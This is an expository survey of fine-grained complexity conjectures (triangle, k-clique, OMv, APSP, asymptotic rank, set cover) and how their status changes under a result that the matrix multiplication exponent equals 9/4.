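The other hypothesis is that determining which edges lie in a triangle requires time m^(4/3) in graphs with m edges and three parts of similar size. Claude's algorithm does not help here, because it needs one part to be much smaller than the other two. The hypothesis already implies many of the lower bounds that used to follow from 3SUM. The degree split of Alon, Yuster and Zwick takes time m^(18/13), so there is a gap between its running time and the hypothesized lower bound.

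### The triangle and k-clique hypotheses

The triangle hypothesis states that finding a triangle takes time n^ω, and the k-clique hypothesis generalises this to time n^(ωk/3) for finding a k-clique. With ω = 9/4, these bounds are n^(9/4) and n^(3k/4).

| k | Exponent with ω < 2.371177 | Exponent now | Exponent if ω were 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.371 | 2.25 | 2 |
| 6 | 4.742 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 12 | 9.485 | 9 | 8 |
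| 30 | 23.712 | 22.5 | 20 |

When 3 divides k, the hypothesised bound equals the running time of the best known algorithm. For other k, the bound can be lower. With four vertices, the bound is n³ and the algorithm takes n^3.125. With five, the bound is n^3.75 and the algorithm takes n⁴.

Until October, ETH gave separate evidence that the exponent must grow in proportion to k, because an algorithm running in time f(k)·n^o(k), for any function f, would have refuted ETH. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, notes that the reductions go only from satisfiability to clique detection, so the new satisfiability algorithms are not known to speed up clique detection. The k-clique hypothesis therefore lost some support but was not refuted. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) looks for lower bounds under a weaker assumption, that no algorithm finds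 k-cliques in time f(k)·n^c with the same constant c for every k.

### From cliques to parsing

In 2015, Amir Abboud, Arturs Backurs and Virginia Vassilevska Williams used the k-clique hypothesis to show that Valiant's parser is essentially optimal. Their reduction turns a graph into a text and uses the same context-free grammar for every graph.

To search for a clique of 3m vertices, we first list all cliques of m vertices, of which there are at most n^m. We then build a text with three sections, each containing a code word for every m-clique. A code word lists the clique's vertices and their neighbours, so it has about n letters, up to logarithmic factors. The grammar produces the text exactly when we can pick one code word from each section whose cliques together form a clique of 3m vertices.

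A context-free grammar can make the necessary comparisons because it can match a string with a later one in reverse order, just as it matches brackets. It splits each code word into two halves and makes three comparisons that nest without crossing. It compares the first word's second half with the second word's first half, the second word's second half with the third word's first half, and the first word's first half with the third word's second half.

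The text has length N = n^(m+1), up to logarithmic factors. If a parser takes time N^c, we can find 3m-cliques in time n^(c(m+1)). Under the k-clique hypothesis this must be at least n^(9m/4), so

c ≥ (9/4)·m/(m + 1).

The bound is only 1.125 for m = 1, reaches 2 at m = 8, and approaches 9/4 as m grows. A parser running in time N^2.2 would contradict the hypothesis at m = 45, because it would find cliques of 135 vertices in time n^101.2, while the hypothesis requires n^101.25.

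Under the k-clique hypothesis, parsing with a fixed grammar therefore takes time N^(9/4), which matches Valiant's algorithm. Before November, the conditional bound was N^ω for an unknown ω, so an N^2.2-time parser would have been compatible with the hypothesis if ω had turned out to be 2.2 or less. The same method gives a conditional lower bound of N^(9/4) for RNA folding, the problem of finding the largest set of non-crossing pairs of matching bases in an RNA sequence.

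### Is the arithmetic lower bound evidence?

The theorem about ω comes close to the hypothesis for triangles. A circuit that adds up the weighted triangles of a graph needs n^(9/4) operations. All known algorithms that beat n³ by a fixed power use arithmetic to compute matrix products, so better arithmetic algorithms for full products cannot make them faster. A faster algorithm for finding triangles would have to exploit the fact that the matrix entries are bits, or that the answer is only yes or no. So far, no algorithm has used either fact to improve on n^ω by a fixed power of n.

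Some of the refuted hypotheses also had lower bounds in restricted models. Kerr proved in 1970 that a program that uses only minimums and additions needs n³ operations for a (min,+)-product. 3SUM needs n² steps in a model that can only test the signs of linear expressions in three of the inputs. Both theorems are still true, but they don't apply to the October algorithms, which hash or rearrange the weights and then count with ordinary integer arithmetic that these models don't allow.

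The history of hypercliques is an even closer parallel, because the evidence for their hardness was algebraic. The polynomial for 4-cliques in a hypergraph of triples is the sum of A_xyz·B_xyw·C_xzw·D_yzw over all x, y, z and w. It has tensor rank n⁴, the largest possible. Austrin, Kaski and Kubjas also proved a lower bound of n⁴ for algorithms that combine the four arrays in any fixed order, such as A with B and C with D.

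Fischer avoided both barriers by rewriting the polynomial as a signed sum of many smaller ones. The algorithm evaluates some of these by pairing A with B and C with D, and others by pairing B with C and D with A, because neither order is fast for all of them but at least one is fast for each. Alman and colleagues used the Baur–Strassen theorem to transfer such a saving to the higher-dimensional matrix product whose rank had been the original evidence for the hypothesis.

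This workaround is not available for triangles, because the n^(9/4) lower bound for the triangle polynomial covers all arithmetic circuits, whatever order they perform their operations in. Fischer's algorithm uses only additions, subtractions and multiplications, and it avoids the earlier barriers because they covered only some of these circuits.

For larger cliques, the theorem gives much weaker support. For k = 6, the algorithm groups the vertices in pairs and multiplies n² × n² matrices. Each matrix has n⁴ entries, but they depend on only 15n² edge weights, n² for each pair of layers. The theorem about ω concerns matrices whose entries are all independent, so it does not show that this product takes time n^4.5. Fixing all edge weights except those among three of the six layers leaves the triangle polynomial, which gives a lower bound of only n^(9/4).

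Chukhin proved unconditionally that constant-depth circuits of AND and OR gates need at least about n^(k/4) gates to find a k-clique when k grows slowly with n. Benjamin Rossman had already proved a bound of this form for constant k. The exponent is a third of the hypothesised 3k/4, and the model is very weak, since such circuits cannot compute the parity of n bits with polynomially many gates.

The theorem is therefore good evidence for the triangle hypothesis but provides little evidence about the 135-vertex cliques that the parsing bound depends on.

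### Orthogonal Vectors and online products

The Orthogonal Vectors conjecture is still open. It states that for every ε > 0 there is a constant c such that no algorithm finds an orthogonal pair among n vectors of dimension c·log n in time n^(2−ε). The best known algorithm takes time n^(2−1/O(log c)), which approaches n² as c grows. Fast matrix multiplication does not help, because computing all n² inner products takes n² steps. Many quadratic lower bounds for comparing strings, such as the one for edit distance, follow from this conjecture without assuming SETH.

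The conjecture also has a version for k lists, with a bound of n^k. Chukhin proved this version for constant-depth circuits when the dimension is a sufficiently large power of log n. The hyperclique hypothesis no longer supports it for larger dimensions.

In the online matrix–vector problem (OMv), an algorithm can first preprocess an n × n Boolean matrix M. It then receives n vectors one at a time and must multiply each by M before seeing the next. If the vectors arrived together, this would be a Boolean matrix product and take time n^(9/4). The OMv hypothesis is that the online version takes time n³. The best known algorithm takes n³/2^Ω(√log n), which saves less than any fixed power of n.

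*Amortized Cell-Probe Lower Bounds for Dynamic Boolean Problems* (2026) confirms that the refutations of 3SUM, APSP and SETH do not refute the standard OMv hypothesis. *Partially Dynamic Algorithms for Single-Source Temporal Paths* (2026) still uses OMv for graphs whose edges exist only at certain times. If the hypothesis holds, no algorithm can answer reachability queries from a fixed vertex in such a graph with both sublinear update time and subquadratic query time.

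Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted the three hinted variants of OMv only for thin hints. In the simplest variant, where the hint is a t × n matrix, their counterexample works for t up to about n^0.12. *Thin matrix products up to D <= N^0.172 and lossless reductions* (2026) extended the underlying method to about n^0.172.

The conjectures, restricted to wider hints, still support the main lower bounds for the dynamic matrix inverse. For hints of width n^τ, they imply that either changing a column takes time n^(ω(τ)−τ) or querying a row takes time n^(1+τ). Because ω(1/2) = 2, both bounds are n^1.5 at τ = 1/2, which matches the best known algorithm for column changes.

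### Status in December 2026

For refuted hypotheses, the third column gives the time of an algorithm that beats the old bound.

| Hypothesis | Bound before October 2026 | Bound or algorithm now | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | n² | n^1.9992 | refuted |
| k-SUM, odd k ≥ 5 | n^((k+1)/2) | n^((k+1)/2−ε) | refuted for integers |
| k-SUM, even k ≥ 4 | n^(k/2) | unchanged | open |
| APSP | n³ | n^2.9995, since lowered to about n^2.993 | refuted |
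| Exact Triangle | n³ | n^2.9983 | refuted |
| Zero-weight k-clique | n^k | n^(k−ε) | refuted |
| Directed APSP, unit lengths | n^2.5 | about n^2.498 | refuted |
| Hinted OMv, three variants | the obvious methods are optimal | the same, for wider hints only | refuted for thin hints |
| ETH and SETH | 2^(cn) for 3-SAT; no (2−ε)^n for all clause widths | 2^o(n) for every fixed clause width | refuted |
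| Hyperclique, four vertices, edges of three | n⁴ | n^3.957 | refuted |
| k-AP, k = 4 | N² | N^1.979 | refuted |
| Triangle | n^ω, with ω < 2.371177 | n^(9/4) | open |
| k-clique | n^(ωk/3) | n^(3k/4) | open |
| Triangles through every edge, three equal parts | m^(4/3) | unchanged | open |
| Satisfiability, unrestricted clauses | 2^n | unchanged | open |
| SH | no 2^(L^(1−ε)) | unchanged | open |
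| Orthogonal Vectors | n² | unchanged | open |
| OMv | n³ | unchanged | open |

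## Theorems and conjectures that needed ω = 2

Many researchers expected ω = 2, and their papers contain theorems that assume it and conjectures that imply it. Parts of the arguments behind these results and conjectures can still be useful with ω = 9/4.

### Replacing the premise

Substituting ω = 9/4 into the proof is the simplest repair, but it can fail if the result depends on a small margin. Björklund and Kaski (2023), in *The Asymptotic Rank Conjecture and the Set Cover Conjecture*, cite an algorithm by Jesper Nederlof that solves the travelling salesman problem on bipartite graphs in time 1.9999^n if ω = 2. This improves on 2^n by a factor of only 1.00005 per vertex, and slower matrix multiplication could easily eliminate that saving.

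The other repair is to assume that a word RAM can multiply integer matrices in time n², which ω = 9/4 does not rule out. This restores the old running times of most algorithms that relied on ω = 2, because they use the product only as a subroutine. Transitive closure needs only Boolean products, but Seidel's algorithm for distances needs integer products because it also adds up distances over neighbours. The assumption does not help with statements about tensor rank, because those are about arithmetic complexity.

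### Fischer's equivalence for shortest paths

In March 2026 Fischer (2026), in *Universe Reduction for APSP*, showed that three hypotheses are equivalent if ω = 2 and a certain conjecture in combinatorics is true:

- **APSP:** computing all distances takes time n³ if the edge weights are integers up to a large enough fixed power of n.
- **Strong APSP:** it takes time n³ even if the weights are at most n^(3−ω). At this size, the known algorithm for small weights, which takes time n^ω·u for weights up to u, reaches n³.
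- **Directed unweighted APSP:** Zwick's algorithm is optimal for directed graphs without weights.

The algorithms of October 2026 refuted all three, so the equivalence is now trivial. But Fischer's reductions are also algorithms, and we can still ask what they achieve with ω = 9/4.

The main tool is a new kind of matrix rank called select-plus rank. A matrix A has select-plus rank at most r if there are r column vectors U₁, …, U_r and r row vectors V₁, …, V_r such that every entry A_ij is the sum of entry i of U_ℓ and entry j of V_ℓ for some ℓ. For example, a matrix with integer entries from 0 to u has rank at most u + 1, because one pair of vectors can represent each value. Fischer's algorithm computes a (min,+)-product in truly subcubic time if one of the matrices, or a close approximation of the result, has rank at most n^(3−ω−ε) and the corresponding vectors are given. With ω = 9/4, this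 bound is n^(3/4−ε).

To reduce small weights to no weights, we divide all entries of A and B by a number q and round down. We call k a pseudo-witness for position (i, j) if it gives the smallest sum of rounded entries. If every position has at least p pseudo-witnesses, a random sample of about n/p indices contains one for each position, so the product of the rounded matrices has rank about n/p. Undoing the rounding adds one of about q possible remainders, which raises the rank to about nq/p. Fischer's algorithm is fast if this rank is below n^(3/4), so in the hard cases positions have at most about q·n^(1/4) pseudo-witnesses.

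For q = n^(1/4) this is √n, few enough to list them all. We divide the n indices into √n random groups and, for each group, multiply an n × √n matrix by a √n × n matrix. If the original weights were at most n^(3/4), the rounded ones are at most √n, and these are exactly the products in the hardest stage of Zwick's algorithm. Improving this stage to n^(2.5−ε) would therefore also give a truly subcubic algorithm for weights up to n^(3/4). With ω = 2, the factor n^(1/4) would disappear, and the same argument with q = √n would cover weights up to n.

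The step from small weights to arbitrary ones relies on the combinatorial conjecture. Fischer first reduces the problem to graphs with at most n different weights, whose pairwise sums also take few different values. The next step replaces the weights with small numbers without changing the order of these sums. For the weights 1000, 2000 and 3000, we can divide by 1000. The conjecture is that every set X with few pairwise sums has a large part for which numbers from 0 to |X| suffice. Proven results of this kind cover too small a part of X.

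| Reduction | If ω = 2 | With ω = 9/4 |
|---|---|---|
| A faster algorithm for unweighted graphs gives one for small weights | weights up to n | weights up to n^(3/4) |
| A faster algorithm for small weights gives one for all weights, under the conjecture | from weights up to n | from weights up to n |
| A faster algorithm for all weights gives one for unweighted graphs | yes | yes |

The first two reductions fit together when ω = 2, but ω = 9/4 leaves a gap between n^(3/4) and n, so the proof of equivalence fails even if the combinatorial conjecture is true. Assuming that integer products take time n² on a word RAM would close the gap.

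Fischer had expected a difficulty of this kind. The equivalence would have tied ω closely to the constant μ in Zwick's running time n^(2+μ), but the only general relation between them was μ ≤ 1/(4 − ω), with equality when ω = 2. For ω = 9/4, this bound is 4/7, while μ is 1/2.

The first reduction does not currently give a faster algorithm. With an exponent of 2.498 for unweighted graphs, it gives at best n^2.998 for weights up to n^(3/4), while the direct algorithms take n^2.993.

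Fischer also proved lower bounds of n^2.5 assuming only the APSP hypothesis, without ω = 2 or the combinatorial conjecture. One is for All-Pairs Bottleneck Paths, the problem of finding, for every pair of vertices, the largest capacity of a single path between them. The best algorithm Fischer cites takes time n^((3+ω)/2), which matches the lower bound only if ω = 2, so the bounds would now differ even if the APSP hypothesis had survived.

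### Strassen's asymptotic rank conjecture

In 1994 Strassen made a conjecture about tensors in general that would have implied ω = 2. Nesting n copies of a c × c × c tensor gives a tensor of side c^n. Its rank is R^(n+o(n)) for some number R, called the asymptotic rank of the original tensor. If the original tensor is concise, meaning that no change of basis makes it fit into a smaller array, then the nested tensor has rank at least c^n, so R is at least c. Strassen conjectured that R = c if the original tensor is also tight.

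A tensor is tight if, in suitable bases, we can label the positions along each of its three sides with distinct integers so that the three labels of every nonzero entry sum to zero. The tensor of 2 × 2 matrix multiplication is tight. It has side 4, and its nonzero entries correspond to the triples A_ij, B_jk, C_ki, with indices 0 and 1. We can label A_ij with i − 2j, B_jk with 2j − 4k and C_ki with 4k − i. These labels sum to zero, and the four on each side are distinct.

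Nesting n copies of this tensor gives the tensor for multiplying 2^n × 2^n matrices. Under the conjecture, the nested tensor would have rank about 4^n, the square of 2^n, so ω would be 2. But with ω = 9/4 the rank is at least (2^n)^(9/4), or about 4.757^n, so the conjecture is false over every field, although its conclusion still holds for some tensors.

### Disjoint subsets with equal sums

Let S be a set of N elements of a finite abelian group G, such as the integers modulo m under addition, and suppose that no three disjoint subsets of S, not all empty, have the same sum. Coppersmith and Winograd conjectured in 1990 that such sets exist with N growing faster than log |G|, and showed that this would imply ω = 2.

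The connection goes through a 3 × 3 × 3 tensor with a 1 in position (0, 1, 2) and its five rearrangements. If its asymptotic rank is R, the laser method gives

R³ ≥ (27/4)·2^ω.

If R were 3, this would give ω ≤ 2.

A set S of the right kind brings R close to 3, at least in groups without elements of order 3:

1. The entries of N nested copies correspond to triples of words of length N over the letters 0, 1 and 2. A Fourier transform computes, with 3^N products, the sum over all triples whose letters add up to 0 modulo 3 at every position. The three letters at a position are then either all different, as we want, or all equal.
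2. To exclude equal letters, assign one element of S to each position. Add up the elements at all positions where a 0 occurs, over all three words, and require the result to be the sum of S. Do the same for the letter 1. If the letters always differ, each position counts exactly once and both conditions hold.
3. If some positions have equal letters, the conditions force the positions with three 0s, three 1s and three 2s to have equal sums. But these are three disjoint subsets of S, so they must all be empty.

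Keeping track of the two sums multiplies the number of products by |G|². If |G| grows more slowly than any exponential in N, this factor makes no difference in the limit, so R = 3.

With ω = 9/4, however, R is at least 3·2^(1/12), or about 3.178. In these groups |G| is therefore at least 2^(N/24), so S has at most 24·log₂|G| elements.

The conjecture had been known to be false since 2016. A set S with N elements has 2^N subsets, so at least 2^N/|G| of them have the same sum. Eric Naslund and Will Sawin proved that any family of substantially more than 1.89^N subsets contains a sunflower, which is three sets in which every two have the same intersection. Removing this intersection leaves three disjoint sets with equal sums, which S must not have. The group must therefore have at least about 1.058^N elements. ω = 9/4 gives a weaker bound of about 1.029^N.

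### Puzzles and pairs of sets

Henry Cohn, Robert Kleinberg, Balázs Szegedy and Chris Umans made two further conjectures in 2005. Their approach labels matrix entries with group elements so that multiplying two formal sums over the group also multiplies the matrices. In an abelian group H, a Fourier transform does this with |H| products. A single matrix product gains nothing in an abelian group, so the aim is to fit many independent ones into the same group. If L matrix products fit, each with a schoolbook count of v multiplications, an inequality of Schönhage gives

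L·v^(ω/3) ≤ |H|.

The first conjecture is about strong uniquely solvable puzzles, which are sets U of length-k words in the symbols 1, 2 and 3. In one version, any three words in U that are not all equal must have a position where exactly two of the following hold: the first word has a 1, the second has a 2, the third has a 3. Cohn and colleagues conjectured that such sets can have about (3/2^(2/3))^k words, or 1.89^k.

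Each word in U defines one matrix product inside the group of length-k words modulo 3. The group elements that are nonzero exactly where the word has a 1 index the product's first dimension, and those for 2 and 3 index the second and third. There are two nonzero values modulo 3, so the schoolbook method uses 2^k multiplications. The inequality becomes |U|·2^(kω/3) ≤ 3^k, and the conjectured size of U would give ω ≤ 2. With ω = 9/4, U has at most about 1.784^k words. The same argument modulo 4 lowers the limit to 1.755^k.

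The second conjecture concerns n pairs of subsets A_i and B_i of an abelian group H. For each i, the sums a + b with a in A_i and b in B_i must all be different, and none may equal a sum of an element of A_j and an element of B_k with j ≠ k. The conjecture was that such pairs exist with both |H| and |A_i|·|B_i| close to n².

Combining the pairs three at a time gives about n² independent products of square matrices of side |A_i|·|B_i|, which fit into a group with |H|³ elements. If the conjecture were true, |A_i|·|B_i| and |H| could both be about n². Then n²·n^(2ω) would be at most about n^6, so ω would be 2. If ω = 9/4 and |H| = n², the product |A_i|·|B_i| can be at most about n^(16/9).

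In 2016 Jonah Blasiak and colleagues, including Cohn and Umans, refuted the puzzle conjecture. They also showed that this approach cannot give ω = 2 in abelian groups where adding any element to itself a fixed number of times gives zero. Their theorem did not rule out the second conjecture in cyclic groups, for example, but the proof that ω = 9/4 does.

### The clash with set cover

The k-Set Cover problem is to decide whether t subsets from a given family, each with at most k elements, cover a universe of n elements. The set cover conjecture is that for every ε > 0 there is a k for which no algorithm solves the problem in time (2−ε)^n, up to polynomial factors. Björklund and Kaski proved that this conjecture and the asymptotic rank conjecture cannot both be true.

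The proof reduces set cover to choosing one set from each of three families so that the three sets partition the universe. For a single element, a 2 × 2 × 2 tensor has a 1 for each of the three ways to put that element in exactly one set. This tensor has asymptotic rank 2, which leads to an algorithm with running time 2^n for a universe of n elements.

Three nested copies form a tensor of side 8 with 27 ones. Deleting three of the ones lets us reduce the side to 7, which gives a tensor Q. Under the rank conjecture, Q has asymptotic rank 7, so a block of three elements would take a factor of 7 instead of 8. The algorithm then misses some partitions, but after a random rearrangement it keeps a given partition with probability about 24/27 per block. Repeating it to make up for this multiplies the time by about 27/24 per block, and 7·27/24 = 7.875 is still less than 8. Björklund and Kaski apply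 Q to a small part of the universe and reach a time of (2 − 1/100000)^n.

Pratt (2023), in *A stronger connection between the asymptotic rank conjecture and the set cover*, found a shorter proof and a much faster conditional algorithm that runs in time about 1.89^n. It uses tensors T_m whose ones represent the partitions of 3m elements into three sets of size m. The side of T_m is N = (3m choose m), which grows like 6.75^m, or about 1.89^n for n = 3m elements. *Fast Deterministic Chromatic Number under the Asymptotic Rank Conjecture* (2024) removed the randomness and extended the method to sets of unequal size, mainly to compute the chromatic number of a graph. Björklund and Kaski also obtained an algorithm for directed Hamiltonian cycles that runs in time (2−ε)^n.

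The running times of all these algorithms depended on a false conjecture, so they are no longer proven. The argument against the set cover conjecture no longer holds either, but this does not make that conjecture true. It had been expected to follow from SETH, which is also false.

### Rank bounds that would still be enough

The set cover algorithms need a rank bound only for particular tensors. Björklund and Kaski's calculation works whenever R·27/24 < 8, where R is the asymptotic rank of Q, so any R below 64/9 (about 7.11) is enough. R is at least 7 because Q is concise, and at most 8 because Q is part of three nested copies of the original tensor.

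Pratt showed that the set cover conjecture implies an asymptotic rank above N^1.08 for the tensors T_m. The conjecture would also be false if even one T_m had ordinary rank at most 2·8^m/(9m). The known upper bound is 8^m/2. No T_m with m ≤ 11 can meet the required bound, because the rank is at least N and the bound is smaller than N. For m = 12, N is 1,251,677,700 and the rank would have to be at most 1,272,582,902.

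If Strassen's conjecture is weakened to an asymptotic rank of at most c^(1+δ) for every tight tensor of side c, then 1 + δ must be at least 1.125, because 2 × 2 matrix multiplication has side 4 and asymptotic rank 4^(9/8). Pratt's argument requires an exponent of at most 1.08, and Björklund and Kaski's requires one below about 1.008. A replacement conjecture strong enough for either argument therefore has to exclude matrix multiplication.

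One candidate is the conjecture that every T_m has asymptotic rank at most N^1.08. The smallest of these tensors, T₁, is the 3 × 3 × 3 tensor from Coppersmith and Winograd's argument. Its asymptotic rank is at least 3.178, so Strassen's original conjecture fails for it. This lower bound is about 3^1.053, which is below 3^1.08 and so does not contradict the candidate.

### Why people expected ω = 2

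Part of the appeal of ω = 2 was aesthetic. "I want the exponent to be two because it's beautiful," Umans told Quanta Magazine in 2021, though he admitted that scientific and wishful thinking are hard to tell apart on this question.

*When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026), which Gasarch wrote on Computational Complexity between the two proofs, discusses whether "pretty" numbers are more likely to be optimal. One pretty number that was not optimal is 3/2, the approximation factor for the travelling salesman problem with the triangle inequality. It had stood since 1976 and looked final until a 2020 algorithm improved it by 10^−36. Gasarch later recalled there that 2.37117 had seemed too ugly to be optimal, while 2.25 was pretty enough.

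Gasarch had expected either a better algorithm or a long period without one, which would have made 9/4 more plausible as the value of ω. A proof that 9/4 is optimal had not occurred to him. He compares this to trisecting an angle with ruler and compass, which people long believed impossible without knowing what a proof of impossibility would look like.

Aaronson, who had never been convinced that ω = 2, felt vindicated. He assumes that proofs released directly by OpenAI or Anthropic are correct unless he hears otherwise, but he thinks it may take years to understand them.
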